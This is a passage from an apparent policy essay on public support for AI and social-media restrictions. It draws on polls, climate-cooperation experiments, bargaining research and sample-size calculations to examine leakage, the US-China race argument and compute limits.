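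Similarly, Pureprofile, a company that sells survey data, reported in June that 78% of under-16s were still on social media, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). Pureprofile also found children moving to YouTube Kids and Discord, which are both permitted, although Discord may not reassure parents who worried about strangers contacting their children.

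### Does support fall once people know?

In late May 2026, nearly six months after Australia's ban began, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 9,750 American adults whether they would support a ban on social media for under-16s. Support was 56%, with 21% opposed and 23% not sure. The question did not mention Australia or the chance that children would stay online anyway, and Pew had not asked it before, so the survey cannot show whether news of children staying online despite Australia's ban has changed anyone's mind.

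As a rough guess, if news of leakage had the average effect found for evidence against policies in the experiments on failing ones, support of 56% would drop to about 50%. Allowing for the uncertainty in that average, support would end up between 47% and 54%. The ban would lose its clear majority but keep most of its support. People who answered "not sure" might move more, since they have less of an opinion to defend.

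Leakage could also increase support for a stricter rule. An American who hears that Australian platforms barely checked anyone's age might want proper checks. In the same Pew survey, 78% favoured making people verify their age before using social media, up from 71% in 2023. Similarly, Germans who had to choose often preferred a strict ban on cars or sugar because they thought it would work better.

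Stricter checks would put some of the burden on adults, because a site can only identify children by checking everyone. Lueks and colleagues warn that people could lose privacy and anonymity, and that some could be shut out because the checks misjudge them or because they lack the right documents. They also point out that people who don't accept a system of checks have more reason to evade it. Low support could therefore cause evasion as well as result from it, so finding more evasion and lower support in the same country is weak evidence of which came first.

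*Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026) reported that the Australian government responded to the bad results by comparing the ban with minimum drinking ages. The comparison has some merit, because American teenagers have always found ways to drink, yet about three-quarters of adults in a 2014 Gallup poll opposed lowering the drinking age from 21 to 18. But the drinking age is old and familiar, and shops mostly enforce it. People may be less patient with a new law that most children ignore from the first week.

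A survey experiment could separate these possibilities. One group would read that most Australian children had kept using social media, a second would read the same thing with the explanation that platforms had failed to check ages, and a third would read neither. If support fell only in the first group, people would still be willing to support a ban that companies had not yet enforced, and a government could regain lost support by enforcing it.

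### Unapproved AI at work and school

Employers who forbid AI tools have a similar problem to the platforms, and most of the figures on it come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant to employers, reported in October 2025 that 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% did so every week. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, worked with the University of Melbourne on a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they had hidden their use of it.

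Such figures overstate resistance to bans, because "unapproved" includes tools that an employer has never mentioned, and breaking company policy includes putting confidential documents into a chatbot that the company allows. Software AG, another technology company, asked about bans more directly in 2024. Of the office workers it surveyed who used their own AI tools, 46% said they would refuse to give them up even if their employer banned them. Fewer would probably refuse in practice, since it is easier to say this in a survey than to defy a real employer.

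Students who break AI rules are harder to count, because the rules vary between courses and even between assignments. Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute found in early 2025 that 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work and that 18% had put AI-written text straight into it, which many universities forbid. Kortext, which sells digital study tools to universities, sponsored the survey.

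Some of the earliest bans did not last. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the policy that May. The block did not cover pupils' own phones or home computers, so it most affected children who had neither and relied on school computers.

JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in early 2023. By the summer of 2024, the bank had given tens of thousands of them its own assistant, which ran on an OpenAI model. The bank kept clients' data under its control and the staff got most of what they had wanted, so they had much less reason to evade the restriction. Some employees will still prefer the tools they know. In Microsoft's survey, 41% of those who used unapproved tools did so because they were used to them from home, and 28% because their employer offered no approved one.

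## Restrictions that do not bind rival countries or companies

A bank can win back staff who use outside chatbots by giving them a good one of its own, but it cannot control what rival banks do. Governments have the same problem. If the United States barred its companies from training AI models above a certain size, Chinese companies could still train them. Opponents of such limits make the futility argument, which holds that the rule would burden Americans and bring them little benefit because someone else would build the restricted system anyway.

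*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls fear of falling behind a powerful political argument against AI regulation and gives examples from both parties, including Republican senator Ted Cruz's "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's "we want to win against China". Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump opposes slowing AI down for the same reason, although some of the people asking for a slowdown run leading AI companies.

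### What the futility argument claims

One of the argument's three complaints is that a limit brings less benefit when rivals ignore it. How much less depends on the danger. Suppose the United States and China each run a 5% risk that a developer loses control of a powerful model. The chance that this happens in at least one of them is just under 10%. If only the United States stops, the chance falls to 5%, so the limit still prevents about half the danger. It would prevent less if American researchers and investors moved to China and raised the risk there. A rule that keeps children off companion chatbots loses little of its benefit when rivals ignore it, because it protects American children whatever children elsewhere use.

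Another complaint is *unfair burden*. Even if a limit works well, people may resent giving up useful AI while other countries enjoy the extra safety without limiting their own AI. Similarly, a tenant who sweeps the shared stairs every week may stop because her neighbours never take a turn, even though her sweeping keeps the stairs clean.

The remaining complaint is *loss of position*. While one country holds back, its rivals may build better weapons and win more of the market. This could turn people against a limit even if they think it would make AI safer and don't mind other countries free-riding. For example, a treaty between the United States and its allies would spread the burden more fairly but would not stop China from pulling ahead.

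The same complaints arise between companies, because a developer that delays a risky model may lose customers to one that doesn't. But a government can address this with a national law that binds every developer in the country. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 65% of likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. The question did not mention competition, so the answers may reflect distrust of companies more than a wish to hold rivals to the same rule.

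### Evidence from climate policy

Most research on whether public support for a policy depends on what other countries do concerns climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays for a benefit that everyone shares, so if other countries do not cut theirs, people can object both that the benefit is smaller and that the burden is unfair. Losing ground to rivals matters less than it does with AI, because a neighbour's coal power stations are not a threat in the way that its military AI might be.

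*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) reports two international polls in which most people said they would act on climate change whatever others did. In a 2009 poll covering the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% wanted to do as much as possible even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not others reached an agreement, and 8% wanted it to act only if they did. Support for acting alone was lower among Americans, at 76% in the first poll and 73% in the second.

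People can tell a pollster that their country should do its best without giving anything up. Tingley and Tomz checked for this and found that people who expected climate action to raise energy prices were at least as likely to favour acting alone as people who did not. But those who accept that energy must cost more may already be more committed to climate action.

Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans, recruited online, what the United States should do about its fossil fuel use in five situations, ranging from most other countries using much more to most using much less. They scored the answers from −100 (a large increase in American use) to 100 (a large cut). The average was 53 when other countries kept their use steady, 64 when they cut it a little and over 70 when they cut it a lot. It did not fall when other countries used more. Across the five situations, 55% of respondents gave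 the same answer every time, 23% consistently followed other countries' example and 5% consistently did the opposite. The sample had about twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but both groups responded in much the same way.

Tingley and Tomz conclude that people will match other countries' sacrifices but won't copy their pollution. That doesn't necessarily contradict the futility argument, because countries that keep their use steady are already refusing to help. The difference between that situation and one in which others make large cuts is more than 17 points, so other countries' participation did matter to these Americans.

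People who resent a country that won't cooperate can also punish it while keeping their own limits. In one survey, respondents read about a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more. In response, 3% wanted the United States to burn more, while 37% wanted to cut off trade. That second share rose to 51% when the country had made its promise in a treaty. Americans who resent China's refusal to limit AI might likewise prefer tighter controls on chip exports to dropping their own rules.

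Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, found that other countries' participation had a stronger effect. They asked 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements in four pairs. The agreements varied in their cost to households, how countries divided the cost, how many countries took part, their share of emissions, who monitored them and what penalties they faced. Raising the number of participants from 20 to 80 made people 9 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement, and raising it to 160 made them 15 points more likely, while doubling the cost from 0.5% to 1% of national income made them 10 points less likely. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, reports that changes in an agreement's design raised American support from 29% to 47%.

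Bechtel and Scheve also examined why the number of participating countries affects support. Going from 20 to 160 countries added 20 points among people who strongly favoured climate cooperation and 9 among those who did not. This suggests a concern about benefit, because people who want lower emissions have the most reason to care how much an agreement achieves. To measure concern for fairness, the researchers gave respondents a chance to win a gift card and asked how much of it they would pass to another winner, depending on what that winner passed to them. People who gave more when the other winner did were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries as other respondents. Concerns about benefit and fairness therefore both seem to influence support, but the experiment did not test concern about loss of position.

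The two teams disagree less than they appear to. Someone who picks an agreement with 160 members over one with 20 might still vote for the smaller one if it were the only choice. Also, every agreement in the experiment had at least 20 members, so no participant judged a country acting alone.

Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain whether they approved of their country introducing a carbon tax. Approval was 53% when the country acted alone and 59% when other major economies introduced one too. The increase is small, but it turned an uncertain majority into a clear one.

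Some respondents also read how well the tax would work. Among those told it would avoid most of the damage from climate change, other countries' participation raised approval from 57% to 62%. Among those told it would avoid only a little, participation made almost no difference. The first result suggests that participation matters for some reason besides the benefit, such as fairness, because the stated benefit was the same with or without it. The second result conflicts with this, since it suggests that participation matters only because it increases the benefit. Respondents may also have doubted that one country's tax could prevent most of the damage, in which case participation raised the benefit they expected even though the stated benefit was the same.

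A second experiment with about 8,000 people, this time including Americans, varied what households would pay at home and in other major economies. Very high costs at home made people 25 points less likely to choose a policy when other countries paid very little, and 21 points less likely when other countries paid a great deal, so fairness seems to matter only a little. Other things being equal, respondents also preferred policies that cost people in other countries less. If they had feared losing ground economically, they should have wanted their competitors to pay more. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that respondents cared about foreign households, or that they expected sacrifices abroad to create pressure for sacrifices at home.

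A government that makes its own restraint conditional may find it harder to persuade other countries to follow. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries, in which a foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious climate policy only when the pledge was unconditional. A US promise to limit AI only if China does would reassure Americans who worry about the race, but it might do little to build support for limits in China.

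### Treaties and pauses

No survey experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied whether China or any other rival joins an AI treaty or pause. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical regulations. They chose international rules about 3 percentage points more often than national ones, compared with a 12-point preference for safety over innovation. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI, where rivals matter most.

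But respondents in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to the race, did not prefer international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The American result doesn't show that Americans are indifferent to what China does, because they weren't told which countries would follow the international rules. Some may have wanted to bind China but disliked giving an international body power over the United States. In Fathom's poll, support for international cooperation fell sharply when it meant giving up American control.

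Polls on a pause have a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in 2023, found that 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, but it did not tell respondents whether other countries would pause too. They may have imagined a worldwide pause, or not thought about other countries at all. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small pilot study with 42 participants, suggests that people consider a joint pause unlikely. Participants put the chance that the United States and China would ever both pause at 13%, or 19% after reading about a conflict driven by AI. The study did not measure whether they wanted a joint pause.

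Telling people that China has signed a treaty might not reassure them either. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Independent inspection might help, since Bechtel and Scheve's respondents were more likely to choose a climate agreement monitored by an independent commission than one in which each government monitored itself. A useful experiment on AI would therefore vary whether the treaty includes independent inspection as well as whether China has signed it.

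### How Americans weigh the race with China

Most Americans say that leading in AI matters, but how strongly they appear to feel depends on how pollsters report their answers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 43% thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and another 34% thought it was somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) used a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), on which 37% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that America must win the race. But the 72% is close to Pew's combined 77%, which includes the 34% who said leading was only somewhat important.

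Neither organization asked what people would give up to lead. Nor did the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, though its respondents rated several goals on the same scale. About 80% called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of musicians, actors and writers who want limits on AI to protect their work. Rating two goals separately doesn't show which one people would choose if they could not have both.

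Other pollsters did make people choose. TIME reported on an AI Policy Institute poll in 2024. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) describes two surveys by the polling company Change Research, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll.

| Poll | What the cautious choice involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, instead of racing to be first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
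| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Respondents were split |

The AI Policy Institute favours a more cautious path for AI, and the wording of its 2024 question helped that side. It described the careful approach as protecting the country from its enemies, so a respondent who cared only about national security could choose it. In another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive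 advantage over China. The 50% wanted a limit that applied to every country, so they were not agreeing to fall behind.

Change Research stated the drawback more plainly, and its summary reports that a majority favored stricter rules but doesn't give its size. The Politico question described a harsher restriction, because a slowdown is meant to slow AI, while stricter rules might do so only a little. That may be why its respondents were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

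America's New Majority Project came closest to measuring how fear of China affects views on AI policy. It asked people what AI policy they preferred, had them consider China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, so two-thirds still did not choose the fastest option. Respondents answered the same question twice with an argument in between, so some may have guessed what the pollsters hoped to hear.

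### Accepting the risk or not believing in it

These polls would show that the futility argument fails to persuade people only if respondents believed that rivals would pull ahead and still wanted the limit. The pollsters did not check whether respondents believed this. A voter who reads that strict rules could "potentially" make America lose its lead may decide that the rules won't have that effect.

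Many Americans don't think the United States leads China in AI. In Pew's June survey, only 12% thought that the United States was more advanced, while 36% thought that China was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from 2019, also found that only a minority of Americans rated either country's AI research the best in the world. When Change Research asked voters about ceding the lead to China, many may have thought that the United States had already lost it.

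It is unclear how people's beliefs about which country is ahead in AI affect their answers about limits. Someone who thinks China is ahead may feel that the United States would lose nothing more under strict rules, or may feel that it must not slow down. Researchers could find out by asking the same people both which country they think is ahead and what they would give up for strict rules.

Differences by age suggest that caring about leading in AI doesn't turn people against rules. In Pew's survey, 56% of Americans aged 65 and over called leading in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. But in Balara's poll, older voters were much more likely than young ones to put protecting the public ahead of innovation. Older people may see no conflict between leading in AI and regulating it strictly, or they may just rate more things as important. Party differences fit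 the futility argument better. Republicans care more than Democrats about leading and are more opposed to regulating AI, though the parties also differ in their views of regulation generally.

The wording of the trade-off also leaves out much of the argument. Change Research asked respondents to weigh stricter rules against the lead over China, and many would have assumed that the rules would make them safer. Someone who accepts the futility argument thinks Americans would lose the lead and still face the danger, because China would build the dangerous system. A majority for stricter rules in that poll is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond if they expected the rules to bring less benefit or an unfair burden.

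Polls cannot show whether a limit would be futile. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model of competing states in which a moratorium serves a country's own interest once the damage from losing control of AI is high enough. On that view, losing the lead matters less if the winner is also likely to suffer from a loss of control. Voters who choose safety over the lead may be reasoning this way, but they may also just dislike AI or doubt politicians' claims about a race.

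An experiment could separate these possibilities by describing the same American pause to everyone while varying whether China also pauses, how much the pause would reduce the danger, and which country would have the stronger AI five years later. Respondents would then say what they had believed about each. If people who believed that China would go on and overtake the United States still supported the pause, the futility argument would have little influence on them. If support held up only among people who doubted this, it could fall quickly after a visible Chinese breakthrough.

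## Adding the effects together: a worked calculation and a test

A voter who expects China to ignore an American pause on AI doubts that the pause will do much good. Someone whose chatbot the government has just banned may care more about what she can use instead. The calculation below puts both concerns on one scale to show how they combine, and when a better alternative makes a rule less popular. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its numbers and it leaves out several effects that other research has found.

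### A simple sum

Suppose each person gives a rule a score and supports it if the score is above zero:

support = e × B − (V − A) − c

- V is the value to her of the use that the rule takes away.
- A is how much of that value her best alternative recovers, so V − A is what she still loses.
- B is the value she puts on the rule's full benefit, such as fewer children coming to harm.
- e is the share of that benefit left after people switch to their alternatives, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
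- c is a general nuisance cost that everyone bears, such as having to prove one's age.

Suppose a ban covers a kind of chatbot that 40% of the public use. Everyone values the full benefit at 60 and the nuisance at 20. Users value the chatbot at 100, and non-users value it at 0.

| Users' best alternative | A | e | Users' score | Non-users' score | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −60 | +40 | 60% |
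| Safe permitted substitute | 70 | 1 | +10 | +40 | 100% |
| Equally risky alternative | 70 | 0.3 | −32 | −2 | 0% |

With no alternative, a user scores 60 − 100 − 20 = −60. A safe substitute cuts her loss from 100 to 30, so her score rises to 60 − 30 − 20 = 10. The risky alternative also cuts her loss to 30, but users who get back 70% of what they had also bring back 70% of the harm. The benefit falls to 0.3 × 60 = 18, and her score is 18 − 30 − 20 = −32.

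Users dislike the ban less when they have the risky alternative than when they have no alternative. Support still falls sharply, because non-users gain nothing from the alternative and lose most of the protection they wanted.

The fall to 0% is exaggerated, since non-users score just below zero. If e were 0.35, they would score +1 and support would return to 60%. Support swings this much because the example treats everyone in a group as identical. If scores instead followed a bell curve around each group's average, with a standard deviation of 40, support would be 53% with no alternative, 74% with the safe substitute and 37% with the risky one.

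### When an alternative raises support

Without an alternative, a user scores B − V − c. With one, she scores e × B − V + A − c. The second minus the first is A − (1 − e) × B, so an alternative raises her support only if

A > (1 − e) × B

An alternative makes a user like the rule more only if what she gets back is worth more to her than the protection she loses. In the example, she gets back 70 and loses 42. A non-user gets nothing back, so his score changes by −(1 − e) × B. That change is zero for a safe substitute, and any other alternative makes him like the rule less.

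If harm returns in proportion to use, as in the third row, the share of value that a user recovers, A ÷ V, equals the share of the rule's benefit that is lost, 1 − e. An alternative then raises her support only if she values the chatbot more than the rule (V > B), however good the alternative is. A mother who occasionally uses the chatbot herself (V = 30) but wants children protected from it (B = 60) would get back 21 points of the chatbot's value and lose 42 points of the rule's benefit.

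The public's average score changes by the share of users times A, minus (1 − e) × B. If 40% of people use the chatbot, the change is 28 − 42, a fall of 14. The risky alternative would raise the average only if more than 60% of people used the chatbot. A workaround may therefore do less damage to support for a rule when most people use the restricted product.

A rival country that ignores the rule lowers e without giving anyone at home an alternative. If a pause in one country removes about half the danger, e is 0.5, and with the same values non-users still score 30 − 20 = +10. Users score −90, lower than before.

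### Findings that would change the result

In this sum, a safe substitute cannot reduce support unless it lowers B. If many users would switch to the substitute without a ban, the ban prevents less harm and B shrinks. If B fell from 60 to 15, non-users would score −5 and oppose the ban. Something similar may have happened in the carbon experiments, where people offered a green default for electricity saw less need for a tax.

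Reactance could turn users against a rule they can escape. If people want the chatbot more when they might still be able to keep it, a workaround raises V as well as A. In the example, a rise of more than 28 points in V would cancel the whole gain from the risky alternative.

The sum may also exaggerate how much leaks matter. Most Britons backed age checks for pornography, although more than half expected them to do little to keep children away. People may value a law partly for the message it sends, and evasion would not reduce that part of its value. If half of the 60 points came from the message, non-users would score 30 + 9 − 20 = +19 in the third row and still support the ban.

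People may feel losses more strongly than gains. For example, respondents who judged packages of policies paid most attention to the costly parts. If users felt each point of loss twice as strongly, they would score 60 − 60 − 20 = −20 even with the safe substitute, and a majority of the public, but not everyone, would support the ban.

Concerns about fairness would work against the message effect, because people who obey a rule may resent neighbours who don't. The sum leaves out this effect and the effect of depending on the authority. Findings are mixed on whether dependence makes people approve of an authority more or less, so the dependence effect could be positive or negative.

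### Alternatives as bargaining threats

This sum counts every point that an alternative recovers, but in the standard model of bargaining, an outside option matters only if it is better than continuing to bargain. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989, *An outside option experiment*) found that this model predicted behaviour in their experiment better than the conventional method did.

Their idea became known as the outside option principle, which Watson states as a formula in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*. Two people divide a sum L, and one of them can walk away and get an amount w instead. If w is no more than half of L, they split L equally. If it is more, she gets w and the other person gets L − w.

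Suppose they are dividing £80. If she can walk away with £20, she still gets £40, because nobody believes she would give up £40 to take £20. If she can walk away with £60, she gets £60. In the £20 case, the conventional method treats the £20 as hers already and splits the remaining £60, giving her £50, so even a poor option improves her deal.

Citizens usually can't negotiate over a ban. A chatbot user has no offer to compare with her substitute, so she uses it, and even a poor one reduces her loss a little. A threshold does appear when pollsters ask only whether people are for or against the ban. With a safe substitute, users in the example score A − 60, so a substitute worth 50 leaves them all opposed, but much less strongly. A seven-point rating would show that change.

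The principle applies more directly to people and companies that do negotiate. An AI developer may threaten to move abroad unless a government relaxes its licence conditions, but the government has little reason to give way if moving would cost the developer more than meeting the conditions.

Two kinds of evidence support the principle. In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, by Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, 136 students in an Oslo laboratory took turns making offers to divide a sum. Students replying to an offer could instead leave with their own option, worth either a quarter or three quarters of the sum. Those with the small option ended up with 42% to 52% on average, close to half, and those with the large one with 70% to 75%. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2018) studied four Austrian reforms of unemployment benefits, which workers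 fall back on if they have no job. Wages rose by less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefit, whereas the conventional method predicts 24 to 48 cents. This fits the principle if most workers would rather keep their jobs than live on the higher benefit.

Other experiments fit it less well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, found that their data largely refuted game theory's predictions. Players without an option demanded more than predicted. People also walk away when theory predicts a deal. In the Oslo experiment, this happened in 26% of games when luck decided who got the large option and in 41% when students earned it. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, attribute such behaviour to fairness, since some of their participants gave up money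 rather than accept an unequal split.

Even an option with no value can change behaviour. Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, describe a 1994 experiment in which pairs bargained over $20 and each round of delay cost one player $2 and the other 10 cents. In theory, the player with the lower delay cost was in the stronger position and should have got nearly all the money. Some pairs also had a right to quit with nothing, which should not have mattered. By the third game, the 75th percentile of first demands by strong players who moved first was 90% of the money without that right, but only 70% with it. The weaker players quit in only 4 of 108 games. The simple sum would give such an option an A of zero. If people respond to rules in the same way, a right of appeal that hardly anyone uses might reduce opposition, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

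People may also respond to alternatives less than a formula implies. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, report that in their earlier work, changing what bargainers would get if talks failed had only 40% to 60% of the predicted effect, depending on the type of bargaining. The outside option principle does not apply to these disagreement payments. Bargainers were strongly drawn to an equal split. If people discounted substitutes as heavily, a safe substitute worth 70 might count for only 35 and leave users opposed to the ban.

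The theory is also unsettled. Watson shows that the outside option principle can fail when the two sides' payoffs from walking away add up to nearly the whole sum they are bargaining over. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, find that a seller facing two buyers can end up with a wide range of prices unless the model includes further assumptions.

### The missing experiment

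No published experiment, including *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, appears to have varied the alternatives people have under an AI rule while keeping the rule the same. A direct test could have respondents imagine a law that stops general-purpose chatbots from advising people about their own health. All respondents would read the same account of who made the law and why.

Researchers would randomly assign each person to read about one of three alternatives. Some would read that no other online service would answer such questions. Others would read about a free official service in which nurses check an AI's answers within an hour. The rest would read that foreign chatbots would still answer and that the law would not punish people for using them. Each of these three groups would be split in two, making six groups, with one half reading that the law will definitely take effect and the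 other that it still needs a vote, which it will probably win.

The workaround is the hardest part to write. If respondents learn that foreign chatbots will still answer, they may conclude that the law won't work, and A and e would change together. The researchers could give all six groups the same figure for how many serious injuries the law will prevent, after allowing for people who get round it. They should then ask respondents how many injuries they think the law would prevent, because some will not accept the figure. A second experiment could keep the alternative fixed and vary the number of injuries prevented.

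*Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes some useful precautions. Respondents first read about the benefits and risks of AI at similar length, so that neither seemed more vivid. To check whether respondents were reading, the researchers included a question about news sources and, in its text, told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok".

Respondents should rate their support from 1 to 7 and say whether the government has the right to make the law, whether they would obey it, and whether they would sign a petition against it. If the simple sum is right and e stays fixed, certainty should make no difference, and the official service and the foreign chatbots should raise users' support equally, provided that people think them equally useful. If the reactance research is right, certainty should raise support, especially among people without a substitute.

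That last prediction is an interaction, meaning the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose certainty raises support from 40% to 50% among people with no alternative, and from 55% to 60% among those with the official service. The effect is 10 points in the first group and 5 in the second, so the interaction is 5 points.

### How many people it would take

An experiment can miss a real effect by chance, so researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting it. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the true effect must then be at least 2.8 times the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the estimate. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, the margin that raises the chance of detection to 80%.

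Near 50% support, a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. For two groups of n people, the standard error of the difference in support is √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), or √(0.5/n). To detect 5 points,

0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.5/n), so n = 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,568

An interaction compares two differences, so it adds up the chance errors of four groups, or cells. With m people in each, the standard error is √(4 × 0.25/m), or √(1/m), and

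0.05 = 2.8 × √(1/m), so m = (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² = 3,136

| What the experiment should detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10-point difference between two groups | 392 | 784 |
| 5-point difference between two groups | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| 5-point interaction in a two-by-two design | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 2.5-point interaction in a two-by-two design | 12,544 | 50,176 |

As a check on the first row, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 389 people per group for a difference between 40% and 50%. The sample size in the last row is sixteen times that in the second. Gelman's title uses this figure because he thinks it reasonable to expect an interaction to be half the size of the main effect.

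An experiment with only 3,136 people in total would have about a 10% chance of detecting a 2.5-point interaction, and if it did, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large. According to a calculation on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, detecting that a second factor weakens an effect by 70% takes four times as many people per group as detecting the effect itself. The first speed-limit experiment had about 25 students per group, so it could reliably have detected only a difference of about 40 points or more on a yes-or-no question.

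The experiment would need 18,816 people across its six groups to detect 5-point interactions, more than the 14,239 in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. With 1,568 people in each group, or 9,408 in total, it could still detect a 5-point difference between any two groups and an interaction of about 7 points.

Asking each person about several rules would be cheaper. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* each judged nine pairs of proposals. But nine answers from one person give researchers less information than one answer from each of nine people. Someone who reads about a law with a substitute and then the same law without one may also guess what the researchers want to know.

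The sample size a test needs depends on who takes part. About a fifth of American adults use chatbots for medical advice. If a substitute raised support by 10 points among them and had no effect on everyone else, the average effect would be 2 points, and detecting it in a sample of the whole public would take 9,800 people per group. A sample of users alone would need only 392 per group. Researchers would still need a separate sample of non-users, because the summed effects imply that a rule would lose most of its support among them if the alternative were leaky.

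### Imagined laws and real losses

People's answers about an imagined law may not match how they would behave under a real one, a problem researchers call hypothetical bias. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* deliberately used invented proposals because this let the researchers vary each feature precisely and kept respondents from thinking about particular laws they already knew. The drawback is that respondents in such a study don't lose anything.

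Some of this bias cancels out, because if respondents overstate their support by 10 points in every group, the differences between groups stay the same. The bias matters more when it varies with the alternative. Respondents may picture the nurse-checked service as quick and friendly, while its real users wait and get vague replies. The experiment would then overstate how much a substitute increases support. People may also say they would use a foreign chatbot and then not do it, or underestimate how soon they would adapt to having none. These errors bias the results in different directions, so researchers can't correct for them with a single discount.

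The test would be better with real stakes. Researchers could give paid volunteers a good chatbot for a month, warn them at the start that it may lose some features, and then remove some. One group would get a substitute, another could still reach the features by a slightly awkward route, and the rest would get nothing. The researchers could record how often people used the substitute or the awkward route, and how much of their payment they would give up to get the features back. That amount would directly estimate V − A for each person.

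Each participant would need a month of attention, so such a study would be much smaller than a survey and could detect only large effects. It would also measure reactions to a researcher's rule rather than a government's. Volunteers who dislike the rule can drop out, and counting who leaves each group would show how much these departures change opinion among those who remain.

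## Limits on computing power and data centres

Volunteers who give up some of their chatbot's features for a month know what they have lost, but most limits on computing power would not take away anything people already use. If governments banned the training of models larger than today's, existing chatbots would still work. Users would lose only the better versions due next year, which they have never tried.

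### Who loses what

Limits on chip sales, large training runs and data centres each affect different people first.

| What the rule limits | Who loses first | What they can do instead | What a chatbot user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers, foreign buyers, small buyers at home | Rent computing power, make their own chips, smuggle | Little, unless computing becomes dearer |
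| Large training runs | A few AI developers and their investors | Train below the cap, train in secret, move abroad | New models arrive later or improve less |
| Building data centres | Developers, landowners, the town's budget | Build in another town | Nothing, unless many places refuse |

If a limit prevented new models from being built, most people could still legally use existing ones. How well those would serve them depends on what they hoped to get from AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails would barely notice a freeze, but someone with an incurable disease may be counting on future systems to help find a treatment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 American citizens in which 57% expected AI to be good for medical research. Only 17% expected it to be good for the country over the next ten years,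 and 42% expected it to be bad. Among people with jobs, 41% worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, so a delay might come as a relief to them.

### Keeping existing models in use

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. He considers a regime that would allow continued use of AI but ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. States would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and inspect one another.

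People could keep using existing models, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He argues that this would reduce the economic cost of restraint and make it politically easier. He expects restraint to become politically harder over time, as businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI and investors bet on further progress. He adds that job losses and misuse might instead increase public support for restraint.

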